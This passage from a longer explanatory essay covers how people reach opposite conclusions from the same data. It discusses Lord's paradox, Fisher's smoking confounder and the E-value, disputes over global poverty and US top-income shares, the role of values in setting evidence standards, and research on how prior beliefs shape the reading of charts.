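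### Lord's two statisticians

In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord described a puzzle in which it is harder to tell whether two people are answering the same question. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints it. A university wants to know how its dining-hall food affects students' weight and whether the effect differs by sex. It weighs every student in September and June and gives the data to two statisticians, whom we can call Nora and Tom.

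Nora compares average weights and finds that neither the boys nor the girls gained anything, so she sees no evidence that the food had any effect. Tom compares boys and girls who weighed the same in September and finds that the boys gained more.

Some invented numbers show how both can be right about the data. Suppose the boys average 70 kg in both months and the girls 60 kg, and that students tend to move halfway towards the average for their sex:

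expected June weight = average for that sex + 0.5 × (September weight − average for that sex).

On average, a boy who weighs 65 kg in September will then weigh 67.5 kg in June, and a girl who weighs 65 kg will weigh 62.5 kg. Tom finds a difference of 5 kg between them. But a boy who starts at 75 kg will fall to 72.5 kg on average, so the boys as a group gain nothing, as Nora says.

Pearl treats September weight as a mediator because sex affects it and it affects how much weight a student gains. Tom estimated that the direct effect of sex, which excludes any effect through September weight, is 5 kg. Boys also start 10 kg heavier on average, and each extra kilogram at the start lowers the expected gain by half a kilogram, so the indirect effect is −5 kg. The direct and indirect effects add up to zero, the total effect Nora estimated. On this view, both statisticians are correct because they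 estimated different effects.

The answer changes if the groups are two dining halls. In a version by Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown, heavier students tend to choose one hall and lighter students the other. September weight now influences which food a student eats, so it is a confounder, and Pearl concludes that Tom is right and Nora is wrong. Wainer and Brown thought each statistician relied on an untestable assumption about what students would have weighed on another diet. Pearl also has to assume there is no other confounder, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact relationship between September and June weights.

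In *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023), Tennant, Tomova and colleagues are not satisfied with the explanation that the statisticians answered different questions. They think researchers who study change usually want to know how much of it the supposed cause could have influenced, excluding random variation and whatever the starting value had already determined. Researchers can use either method to estimate this, but in data like Lord's the two tend to err in opposite directions. Comparing average gains can hide or even reverse an effect, while comparing people with the same starting value can exaggerate it if that value is poorly measured.

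Measurement error alone could produce Tom's result. Suppose no student's true weight changes all year, but each weighing is off by a random amount because of the scales or a recent meal. If these errors vary as much as true weights do among students of one sex, girls measured at 65 kg in September have a true weight of 62.5 kg on average, and their measurements in June will average about that. Tom would find his 5 kg difference even though nobody had gained or lost weight.

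The original data could not show whether the difference came from random error or from weights really moving towards the average, but the university could test this by weighing each student four times in September and using the average. If random error was the whole explanation, Tom's difference would shrink from 5 kg to 2 kg. If the scales were accurate and weights really did move towards the average, it would stay at 5 kg.

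However, neither statistician can tell the university what it wanted to know. Tennant and colleagues point out that Lord never said what the food should be compared with. If boys and girls also ate different food in separate halls, as was likely at the time, no analysis of these weights could separate the effect of sex from the effect of the food.

### Fisher's hidden cause

Scientists faced a much more serious causal dispute in the 1950s, when several studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, accepted the association but doubted that smoking caused the cancer. He suggested that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. The genes would then be a confounder, like the size of a kidney stone.

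He had some evidence that genes influence smoking. Among 51 pairs of identical twins, about a quarter had clearly different smoking habits, compared with about half of 31 pairs of non-identical twins. This did not show that the same genes influence cancer, but the studies of smokers could not rule that out. At that point the evidence fit both theories equally well, though new evidence could change that.

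Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959. They worked out how common Fisher's hidden cause would have to be, given that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and let

- p₁ be the share of smokers who have the hidden cause, and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it;
- r be the risk of lung cancer for people who have it, and s the risk for people who don't.

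Each group's risk is the basic risk s plus the extra risk for those who have the hidden cause:

smokers' risk = s + p₁(r − s)

non-smokers' risk = s + p₀(r − s).

If nobody gets lung cancer without the hidden cause, s is zero, and the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is p₁/p₀. If s is above zero, it adds the same amount to both risks, which brings the ratio closer to 1. So the ratio cannot be greater than p₁/p₀. The hidden cause can therefore explain a ninefold risk only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

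If 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had a gene that causes cancer, the gene alone could make smokers' risk at most six times that of non-smokers. For the gene to explain a ninefold difference, no more than about 11% of non-smokers could have it, since no more than 100% of smokers can. The gene would also have to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because smokers' risk can't be above the risk for people with the gene and non-smokers' risk can't be below the risk for people without it.

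The requirement was even stricter for heavy smokers. In 1956 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that annual lung cancer death rates among British doctors were 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 1.66 per 1,000 for the heaviest smokers. The second rate is about 24 times the first, so the gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers.

This did not prove that smoking causes cancer, since Fisher could have insisted that such a gene existed. But he now had to claim that a very powerful cause of cancer was common among smokers and rare among everyone else, and that nobody had noticed it. Other evidence made this harder to believe. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, too quickly for a change in people's genes to explain, and people who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who carried on.

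Researchers have since tested Fisher's idea more directly. Identical twins have almost the same genes, so if genes explained the whole association, a twin who smoked should have no more risk than a twin who didn't. In a 2017 study of Nordic twins, Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues looked at identical pairs in which only one twin had ever smoked. They found that the rate of lung cancer was about five times as high in the twins who had smoked as in those who hadn't. The estimate is imprecise because few of these pairs included anyone with lung cancer, but even the low end of its range was about double.

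Fisher was right that some genes are linked to both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008 geneticists found such variants on chromosome 15. Each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by about 30%, far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

### The E-value

Cornfield's argument is an early example of sensitivity analysis, which means working out how wrong an assumption would have to be for a conclusion to fail. His condition favours the sceptic, because a hidden cause exactly nine times as common among smokers could explain a ninefold risk only if nobody got lung cancer without it.

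In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure called the E-value, which takes account of both how common the hidden cause is and how strong it is. Suppose it is a times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of cancer by b. It has the greatest effect when every smoker has it, and so 1/a of non-smokers do. If the risk without it is 1 unit, smokers' risk is b and non-smokers' risk is 1 + (b − 1)/a. The hidden cause can therefore make smokers' risk at most

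ab / (a + b − 1)

times as high as that of non-smokers. These combinations would just be enough to explain a ninefold risk:

| Times as common among smokers (a) | Times it must multiply the risk (b) |
|---|---|
| 9 | no finite number is enough |
| 10 | 81 |
| 12 | 33 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 12.4 |

The E-value is the number for which a and b are equal. Writing RR for the observed ratio of risks and setting a = b = E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

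E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For smoking, E = 9 + √(9 × 8) ≈ 17.5. If something seems to lower a risk, researchers use 1/RR instead of RR. They also often calculate an E-value for the end of the margin of error closest to no effect.

John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum criticised the E-value in 2019, and Sander Greenland did so in 2020. One of the main objections is that it is calculated entirely from the risk ratio, so it adds no information about whether a suitable confounder exists. Two studies that both find a doubled risk get an E-value of 3.4, even if one adjusted for income and health and the other for nothing. A real confounder also need not be linked equally strongly to the exposure and the outcome, and several weak confounders may together explain an association that none could explain alone. The E-value covers only confounding and does not account for bad measurements or a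 biased choice of participants. The critics worry that researchers will calculate it automatically, call the result large and stop thinking about what they failed to measure.

These are good reasons not to treat an E-value as a pass mark. VanderWeele and Ding intended people to compare it with what they know about the subject, and the conclusion depends mostly on that comparison. An E-value of 17.5 is impressive for smoking because no known confounder is nearly that strong, but smaller values can be much less reassuring.

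A moderate E-value can be misleading, as research on vitamin C shows. People with more of the vitamin in their blood had less heart disease, with risk ratios of about 0.63 for women and 0.72 for men for a given increase in blood level. The E-values are 2.6 and 2.1, so to explain these results, a confounder would have to more than double the risk and be more than twice as common in one group as in the other. The Heart Protection Study then randomly assigned about 20,000 British adults to take antioxidant vitamins, including vitamin C, or a placebo. The vitamins raised blood levels by a similar amount, but the risk ratio for death from coronary heart disease was 1.06, which is consistent with no effect. People with more vitamin C in their blood probably differed from those with less in many other ways, such as income, diet and smoking.

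### Experiments and negative controls

Random assignment helps because it prevents confounders from influencing who gets the treatment. If a coin toss had decided which kidney patients had open surgery, neither stone size nor the surgeon's experience could have affected the choice. The groups might still differ by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the number of patients grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Simpson's reversal cannot occur if the grouping factor is unrelated to the treatment. In a large trial, random assignment makes the two unrelated, even when nobody has thought of the factor. Random assignment would also help with Lord's puzzle. Tennant and colleagues note that when researchers assign the supposed cause at random, Nora's and Tom's methods estimate the same thing.

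Random assignment doesn't prevent the bias caused by adjusting for a mediator. Even if a coin toss had decided who took the blood pressure drug, dividing the patients by their final blood pressure would hide the drug's benefit.

Such an adjustment can not only hide a benefit but also make something harmful look protective, as Pearl shows with the birth-weight paradox. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight, and babies with a low birth weight are much more likely to die. Yet among those babies, the ones whose mothers smoke die less often than the ones whose mothers don't. This does not show that smoking protects them. A baby may be small because its mother smoked or because of something more dangerous, such as a serious disorder. If the mother didn't smoke, the more dangerous cause is more likely. So comparing only small babies creates a difference between the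 groups that does not exist among all babies.

Many experiments would be unethical, such as ordering people to smoke for 30 years, but researchers can randomly offer smokers help with quitting. The Lung Health Study did this in North America with nearly 6,000 smokers who had early lung disease. After about 14 years, the death rate was 8.8 per 1,000 people a year among those offered help and 10.4 among the rest. Fisher's gene can't explain this difference, because the offers were made at random. The difference in lung cancer deaths alone was too small to rule out chance, though, partly because most of those who got help went on smoking. Sometimes circumstances divide people into groups almost at random, as in John Snow's comparison of London households with different water suppliers.

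When researchers can't run an experiment, they can look for confounding with a negative control, a comparison in which the supposed cause can't have had an effect but the suspected confounder could have. If an association appears anyway, something other than the supposed cause must be producing it.

Studies had found that older people who had the flu vaccine were much less likely to die in winter, but they might have been healthier to begin with. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues tested this by looking at deaths before the flu season, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented any deaths from flu. Among more than 70,000 people aged 65 and over, those who had the vaccine had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people before the flu season and 0.56 times during it. The difference before the season probably arose because people who were already very ill were less likely to get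 vaccinated.

This result shows that a simple comparison of death rates greatly exaggerates the vaccine's benefit, not that the vaccine is useless. Using a negative control also requires assuming that the confounder affects the control comparison in much the same way as the original one. Even if Jackson and colleagues had found no difference before the flu season, some other confounder might have affected deaths only in winter. But supporters and skeptics of the vaccine can both accept that it does not prevent flu deaths when there is no flu.

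## Disputes about words and values

People can agree on the data and its causes but still disagree about what to call the result. Suppose one person's income rises from 1,000 to 2,000 while another's rises from 10,000 to 18,000. The richer person used to earn 10 times as much as the poorer one and now earns 9 times as much, but the gap between them has grown from 9,000 to 16,000. Whether inequality rose depends on whether the word refers to the ratio between their incomes or the difference.

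Relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises. A relative measure stays the same when everyone's income grows by the same percentage, and an absolute measure stays the same when everyone gains the same amount. Suppose one person earns 1,000 and another earns 10,000. If the poorer person's income rises to 2,000, the richer person would need 20,000 to keep the ratio at 10, but only 11,000 to keep the gap at 9,000. Any income between 11,000 and 20,000 lowers the ratio and widens the gap, so the two measures can easily disagree in a growing economy.

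### Barring the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a test for whether people are arguing only about a word:

1. Stop using the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree on the new sentence, they would also agree on the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something else. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

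Two people may disagree about whether Pluto is a planet while agreeing about its size, its orbit and everything else they can think of. If they disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they usually also disagree about what the defendant did.

Suppose Maya thinks inequality fell in the income example and Omar thinks it rose. When they stop using the word "inequality", Maya says that the ratio fell from 10 to 9, and Omar says that the gap grew from 9,000 to 16,000. Each accepts the other's claim. If they have nothing more to argue about, their dispute was verbal.

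They may disagree about more than wording, though. Omar may think that the wider gap lets the richer person outbid the poorer one for housing, a factual claim they could investigate. Or suppose another policy would have produced incomes of 1,500 and 10,000. The ratio and the gap would both have been smaller, but both people would have had less money. If Omar prefers that outcome and Maya doesn't, they disagree about what matters, and more careful wording won't change that. So people who argue over whether "inequality rose" may disagree only about the word, or also about facts or values.

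Chalmers allows for an exception when a language has only one moral word, such as "good". People who stopped using it might then have no way to state a real moral disagreement. He also thinks verbal disputes are sometimes worth having. If a law provides help to the poor whenever inequality rises, somebody has to decide what "inequality" means in that law.

### Charts of global poverty

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a set of charts from Our World in Data, a website founded by the economist Max Roser. One showed the share of people in extreme poverty falling from 94% in 1820 to 10% in 2015. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked that chart in the *Guardian*. Roser defended the figures, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had used similar charts in a book. If they had to argue without using the word "poverty", they would have at least three separate disputes.

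One concerns the poverty line. The chart counted people living on less than $1.90 a day, after adjusting for what money buys in each country. Hickel considered this far too low and proposed about $7.40, which he argued people need for basic nutrition and a normal lifespan. Figures available at the time gave roughly these results:

| | 1981 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1.90 a day | 42% (1.9 billion people) | 11% (0.8 billion) |
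| Under $7.40 a day | 71% (3.2 billion) | 58% (4.2 billion) |

At the higher poverty line, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose, because the world's population grew from about 4.5 billion to 7.2 billion. "Poverty fell" and "poverty rose" can therefore both be true. Researchers can test Hickel's claim about what people need by checking how long people live at different incomes, so that claim is not just about words. But if health improves gradually as income rises, the data will not show a single income at which to draw the line.

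The dispute also concerns the early data. Comparable household surveys go back only to about 1981. For earlier years the chart relied on work by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who combined estimates of each country's total income with estimates of how that income was distributed. Hickel objected that many people had lived partly off common land and forests. If they lost the land and had to work for wages, their recorded income could rise while their lives got worse. Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell replied that the historical estimates try to include food that households grew for themselves.

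Whether those estimates succeed is a question of measurement, and it is hardest to answer for colonised countries with poor records. In 2021 the economic historian Michail Moatsos instead estimated how many people could afford a basic basket of food, heating and housing at local prices. He concluded that about three quarters of the world's people could not afford it in 1820, compared with about 10% in 2018. That is still a very large fall, but his method also needs estimates of what people earned two centuries ago. The evidence is much better for the fall since 1981 than for the early part of the curve.

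The rest of the disagreement is moral. Hickel argued that we should compare the poverty that remains with the world's ability to end it, which has grown enormously. He also gave weight to the number of poor people. Someone who prefers to look at the share of people who are poor can reply that it shows a newborn's chance of being poor. No survey could settle whether a world in which 3 billion out of 5 billion people are poor is better than one in which 4 billion out of 8 billion are. The second has more poor people, but they make up a smaller share of its population (50% against 60%).

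### The top 1% in the United States

Measurement matters more in a dispute about top incomes in the United States. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman disagree with Gerald Auten, who worked at the US Treasury, and David Splinter, who works for Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, Piketty's team finds that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and government transfers rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019, while Auten and Splinter find that it rose only from 8% to 9%.

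The latest exchange focuses on the period since 1979. The figures come from Auten and Splinter's *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) and a reply with the same main title by Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026).

| Top 1% share of national income | Piketty and colleagues | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Before tax, rise since 1979 | 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
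| After tax, 2019 | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| After tax, rise since 1979 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

Both teams start from tax returns and accept that reported income has become much more concentrated. But those returns covered only about 58% of national income in 2019. Each team had to decide who received the rest, which includes untaxed business profits, investment income inside pension funds and income hidden from the tax authorities. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, point out that assuming all of this income is distributed like reported income would be pointless, because the result would copy the distribution in the tax returns. Auten and Splinter depart further from that assumption than Piketty's team does.

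Hidden income has received the most attention. Auten and Splinter traced 2.0 points of a 6-point gap in 2014 to underreported business income, more than to any other source. Piketty's team had allocated this hidden income in proportion to reported positive income. Auten and Splinter used random tax audits, which show that people who report business losses often hide a lot of income.

The share of hidden income that goes to the top 1% depends on how people are ranked. Someone who reports a loss of $100,000 but earned $1 million is near the bottom by reported income and near the top by true income. In Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter cites an audit-based study that put the top 1%'s share of hidden income at 5% by the first ranking and 27% by the second. He says the Piketty team's method gives nearly 50%, and his own gives 16% when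 people are ranked by true income. Piketty and colleagues now use a third definition. They add the hidden income, rank everyone again, and divide the increase in the top 1%'s total income by the amount of income added. This gives 28% for their method and 11% for Auten and Splinter's. A dispute that compares these percentages without checking the definitions is partly verbal.

The factual disagreement is about how far to trust the audits. According to Piketty and colleagues, auditors examine sole proprietors thoroughly but largely miss the income of partnerships and S-corporations, which are private businesses whose profits count as their owners' personal income. Rich people own a large share of these businesses, so audits may find little evasion at the top partly because auditors seldom look there. This is a good reason to doubt the 11% figure, but it doesn't show that 28% is right.

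Piketty and colleagues also argue that tax evasion explains very little of the disagreement about the trend. The pretax gap widened by 3.8 points after 1979, and they attribute only 0.2 points of that to evasion. In their view, Auten and Splinter's breakdown made evasion look more important by combining it with tax-exempt income.

The biggest single item is a legal exemption that few readers of either team's original paper would have noticed. Businesses can deduct depreciation, the value their assets lose each year, from their taxable profits. Tax law often lets them deduct the cost of a machine long before it wears out, so real profits go untaxed. In 2019 partnerships deducted $411 billion more than their assets had lost in value by official estimates, an excess equal to 2.2% of national income. Piketty's team assigned it to people with partnership income or losses, which gave 65% of it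 to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter allocated it using deductions that appear on individual tax returns, mostly those of sole proprietors, which gave the top 1% only 11%. The effect on the top 1%'s share of national income is

2.2% × (65% − 11%) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

Piketty and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here, since they trace the whole excess to partnerships and none to sole proprietors. But Clarke and Kopczuk identify a weakness in their method too. The partnerships with the largest deductions, such as property companies, may have different owners from those that report the most income, which are mainly in finance. In 2024 Auten and Splinter defended their figure by using tax returns that linked businesses to their owners, which gave a similar result. But those data covered all depreciation, so they had to make further adjustments to estimate the excess. Piketty and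 colleagues replied in August 2026 by varying their own assumptions about losses and ownership. In every version, the top 1% received between 55% and 72% of the excess, well above 11%.

Other parts of the gap come from definitions. Piketty and colleagues estimate the contribution of eight items, which together account for about three quarters of the gap. The last column separates disputes about what to count from disputes about who received some income.

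| Item | Gap in 2019 (points) | Growth in gap since 1979 (points) | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 1.2 | 1.1 | measurement |
| Untaxed S-corporation income | 0.5 | 0.5 | measurement |
| Tax evasion | 0.8 | 0.2 | measurement |
| Pension funds' investment income | 0.3 | 0.3 | measurement |
| Profits that companies retain | 0.2 | 0.4 | measurement |
| Sales taxes and tariffs | 0.8 | 0.5 | definition |
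| Public services (after tax only) | 1.5 | 0.8 | definition |
| Government deficit (after tax only) | 0.1 | 0.2 | definition |

Public services such as defence, policing and schools cost 15.7% of national income. Auten and Splinter divide half of this equally, which adds about $4,500 to each person's income, and divide the other half in proportion to after-tax income. Piketty's team divides all of it in proportion to after-tax income, so a billionaire is assigned far more defence spending than a cleaner. Neither method measures how much each person benefits from defence. Piketty and colleagues call the after-tax differences definitional, and readers could avoid this difference by leaving public services out of income.

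Clarke and Kopczuk collect estimates of the top 1% share in recent years that range from under 9% to almost 25%, and they don't think any one measure is best for every purpose. That is sensible advice about definitions, but who owned a partnership in 2019 is a question of fact. Some factual points have already been settled. Auten and Splinter noticed that Piketty's team had counted some transfers between retirement accounts as new income, and the team corrected the mistake. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in The Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, Auten and Splinter report that updated methods change their top shares only modestly and that other assumptions give a narrow range of results. That range is reassuring only if the assumptions they tested include the ones their critics defend. A register linking every US business to its final owners, which Piketty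 and colleagues recommend, would provide better evidence.

### What counts as a harm

People often choose a definition because of what they value. The philosopher Kristen Intemann has used research on home births as an example, because anyone who calls them riskier than hospital births must decide what counts as a harm. The Birthplace in England study, published in 2011, shows why this choice matters. Among low-risk women having their first baby, the baby died or had a serious complication in 9.3 of every 1,000 planned home births and 5.3 of every 1,000 births planned in hospital units led by doctors. But among all the low-risk women in the study, 2.8% of those planning a home birth had a caesarean, compared with 11.1% of those planning to give birth in a doctor-led unit.

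These women chose where to give birth, so other differences between them may explain part of the results. Even if the figures were exactly right, someone who counts only harm to babies could call home birth riskier for first-time mothers, while someone who also counts surgery that women wanted to avoid might not. Researchers can report each outcome separately and let others weigh them, but to give a single verdict on safety they have to decide how much each outcome matters.

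In *The gap and the error arguments for values in science*, Stamenkovic distinguishes two further ways values might enter science. According to the gap argument, some of the background assumptions that Longino described reflect researchers' values. For example, ancient chipped stones may seem to support different accounts of human evolution depending on whether we assume that men's hunting or women's gathering drove it. According to the error argument, researchers must decide how much evidence is enough, and this should depend on the harm a mistake would do.

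As Intemann herself has pointed out, the gap argument does not show that values have to supply the missing assumption. Researchers might instead find out what people did with the stones, for example, by checking them for traces of meat or plants.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of the error argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

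A simple calculation shows how the costs could set the standard. Let p be the probability that the drug is safe, A the cost of accepting that it is safe when it isn't, and R the cost of rejecting it when it is. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)A, and the expected cost of rejecting is pR. Accepting is better when

p > A / (A + R).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should be more than 99% confident before accepting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough.

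In 2000, Heather Douglas applied this argument to research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Toxicologists gave dioxin to rats and had to decide how large a rise in cancer to treat as real. A strict standard lowers the risk of needless regulation because it produces fewer false alarms, but it raises the risk to public health because it misses more real effects. Suppose dioxin raises the share of rats with tumours from 10% to 25%, and researchers compare two groups of 50. They will miss the effect more than a third of the time if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and nearly two thirds of the time if they accept only a 1% risk.

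Douglas found the same problem at an earlier stage, when pathologists decided which rats had cancer. Different experts examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who worried more about missing a cancer had a reason to classify them as cancerous.

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. A scientist who tests a batch of vaccine may not know whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals, and a mistake would be much worse if children received it. Doctors and vets would need different standards of acceptance, but they could use the same probability.

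Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the claim that it is 97%. That objection is weak, because someone can be 97% confident of something without accepting a separate claim about that confidence. Douglas's slides are a harder problem, since a pathologist normally has to classify them before anyone calculates a probability. A pathologist could instead call a slide 60% likely to show cancer, and the statisticians could include that uncertainty in their calculations. That would help, but no study can do this for every small decision. Jeffrey's advice therefore reduces the influence of values but does not remove it.

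Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) object to Rudner's argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*. They argue that a significance threshold only helps scientists decide whether an experiment found a real difference. Accepting a theory takes many kinds of evidence, so the threshold in one test matters less than Rudner suggests. They also think the possibility of error only shows that scientists are fallible, not that social values should decide how much evidence is enough. Bringing in those values could encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people who disagree about values have no shared way to settle their disagreement. In the dioxin case, larger experiments would have addressed the uncertainty itself.

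These are good reasons for researchers to keep a common standard and report their uncertainty, rather than each choosing a threshold to suit their politics. They are less convincing when a regulator has to act before anyone can run a larger experiment, since keeping the usual 5% threshold also has consequences for industry and public health.

If values can't always be kept out of research, we need a way to tell when they do damage. Elizabeth Anderson proposed in 2004 that value judgements may guide research as long as they do not fix the result in advance. In her example, researchers who see divorce only as a loss may ask families only about the harm it did, and will then find nothing else. The psychologist Abigail Stewart and her colleagues, who took a feminist approach, thought divorce might also bring opportunities, so they asked about both good and bad effects. Their values influenced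 the questions, but the families could still have reported that the effects were mostly bad.

By this test, Hickel can choose a poverty line of $7.40 because he thinks people deserve a normal lifespan. The share of people below that line could have risen or fallen, and it fell. Someone who tried several lines and kept the one that made poverty look worst would fail the test, even if every number on the chart was correct.

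## How prior belief shapes which reading looks natural

People can settle on one reading of a chart without noticing that they had a choice, even when they have no stake in the subject. Someone who tries several poverty lines and keeps the most alarming one, by contrast, is choosing deliberately.

### An election nobody cares about

In *Same Data, Diverging Perspectives*, Bearfield, van Weelden and colleagues (2024) showed people the results of three invented student elections and asked who would win the next one.

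| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue party | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Green party | 32.5% | 38% | 47% |

The researchers randomly gave 125 people either a bar chart or a table of the same results, in which Blue had won every year while Green's support had grown. Each person predicted a winner, then picked the pattern that best matched their reasons. Two of the patterns favoured Blue (it won most recently, and it won every year) and two favoured Green (its support is rising, and the gap is shrinking).

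People who saw the bar chart split about evenly between the parties, while people who saw the table leaned towards Blue. Bearfield and colleagues suggest that the green bars look like a single rising slope. Someone reading the table has to compare numbers in pairs, and Blue's number is always larger.

Both predictions are reasonable extrapolations from the data. If each party repeats its average yearly gain, Green will win by 54.25% to 53%. If each repeats its latest gain, Blue will win by 58% to 56%. But both forecasts add up to more than 100%, so neither can be right if these are shares of one vote. The parties' combined share rose from 79.5% to 98% in two years, so Green could grow without taking votes from Blue, but it can't do that for much longer. This limit, which wasn't among the four patterns offered, is a good reason to doubt that Green's rise will continue at the same pace.

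People may also have chosen a winner first and then looked for a pattern to justify it. To check this, the researchers asked another 141 people to pick the most striking pattern before making a prediction. About 62% picked one that favoured Green, and two thirds of them predicted that Green would win. Of those who picked a pattern favouring Blue, 70% predicted Blue. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match), the association between pattern and prediction was 1 when people predicted first, but only 0.36 when they picked a pattern first. Much of the near-perfect match in the first experiment was therefore probably justification after the fact.

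A third experiment, with 271 people, added a line chart of two companies' market shares. People who backed the leader on one chart were somewhat more likely to back the leader on the other. Bearfield and colleagues see signs of different types of reader, some drawn to who is ahead and others to who is gaining. But the correlation between answers to the two charts was only 0.21, so one answer accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. This is weak evidence for lasting types, especially since the first chart could have influenced how people read the second.

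The last experiment tested whether drawing attention to a pattern changes predictions. Of the 376 participants, some saw a bar chart with Blue's wins marked, and others saw one with a trend line over Green's bars. Making these two groups' predictions match would have required moving each person's answer by an average of 13.7 points on a 50-point slider. Fading or recolouring one party's bars had no clear effect.

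Because the researchers assigned the charts at random, the marks must have caused the difference. But a trend line both catches the eye and suggests that whoever drew it thought the trend mattered, and readers may have followed that suggestion. That would help explain why bright colours, which attract attention without suggesting a forecast, had so little effect.

### When readers bring a view with them

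Bearfield and colleagues describe earlier research in which people looked at a chart of global temperatures. Those who believed in climate change tended to look at the rising sections, and those who didn't tended to look at the flat ones. This fits the idea that belief guides attention, but some other difference between the two groups could explain it.

Cindy Xiong and colleagues avoided that problem by supplying the belief themselves. They told participants a story that drew on one pattern in a chart of invented polling data. That pattern then stood out more to the participants, and they expected it to stand out to people who had not heard the story. Psychologists call this the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how something looks to a person who knows less. It may make arguments about charts more bitter than they need to be, because someone who doesn't mention a pattern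 that seems obvious to you can seem dishonest.

A chart's title can have a similar effect. Ha-Kyung Kong and colleagues put slanted titles on charts and found that readers took opposing messages from the same chart. In a follow-up study, slanted titles influenced readers even when the titles didn't match the chart, and readers remembered a main message closer to the title than to the data.

People can examine the data for themselves and still disagree. During the coronavirus pandemic, Lee and colleagues followed Facebook groups in which members who opposed mask rules distrusted journalists' summaries, so they downloaded official data and taught one another to make charts. Some argued that deaths rather than cases should guide policy, because more testing raises the number of recorded cases, and many people who test positive are not seriously ill.

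That is a sound point about what case counts measure. But a low death count doesn't mean the danger has passed, because people die weeks after they catch the virus. A supporter of masks could accept the objection to case counts and still want to act before deaths rose. Lee and colleagues only observed these groups, so their study can't show whether members opposed masks because they preferred to count deaths, or the reverse.

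People also judge a chart by who seems to have made it. In *Visualization Vibes*, Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues showed charts to 15 long-standing users of the social media site Tumblr and interviewed them, having altered the text of some charts to hide the message. The interviewees guessed the designer's age, profession and politics from the fonts, colours and type of chart, and used these guesses to decide how much to trust it. One decided that the designer was "not a researcher, not a scientist". Another trusted a chart more because it looked naïve, as if its designer would not know how to distort the data.

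Considering the source can be reasonable, as it was when Carla and David read the water company's announcement. But a font is much weaker evidence of honesty than a company's record. The interviews show that some people make these guesses, but not how often the guesses change their conclusions.

### Two studies of the death penalty

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published a famous experiment on belief and evidence. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates before and after states introduced it, and the other compared rates in neighbouring states with and without it.

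The two studies always reached opposite conclusions. The before-and-after study found deterrence for half the students and the comparison of neighbours did for the other half, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results. Students on both sides rated the study that supported their view as more convincing and better conducted. After reading both, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

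These two findings need separate treatment, because it can be reasonable to think less of a study whose result surprises you. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 50% chance of being worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. Sara is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and Paul is 20% confident. They both read the study, which reports deterrence.

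| | Credence in deterrence before | Credence that the study is sound, after | Credence in deterrence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara | 80% | 62% | 92% |
| Paul | 20% | 29% | 43% |

Paul is right to think that the study is probably worthless, given what he believed, but his confidence in deterrence still more than doubles. If he and Sara then read a second study of the same general quality that reports the opposite, Sara will return to 80% and Paul to 20%. So they can reasonably disagree about which study is better, but that disagreement alone gives them no reason to move further apart. They would have such a reason only if they also disagreed about something else, as in the examples from Jern and colleagues.

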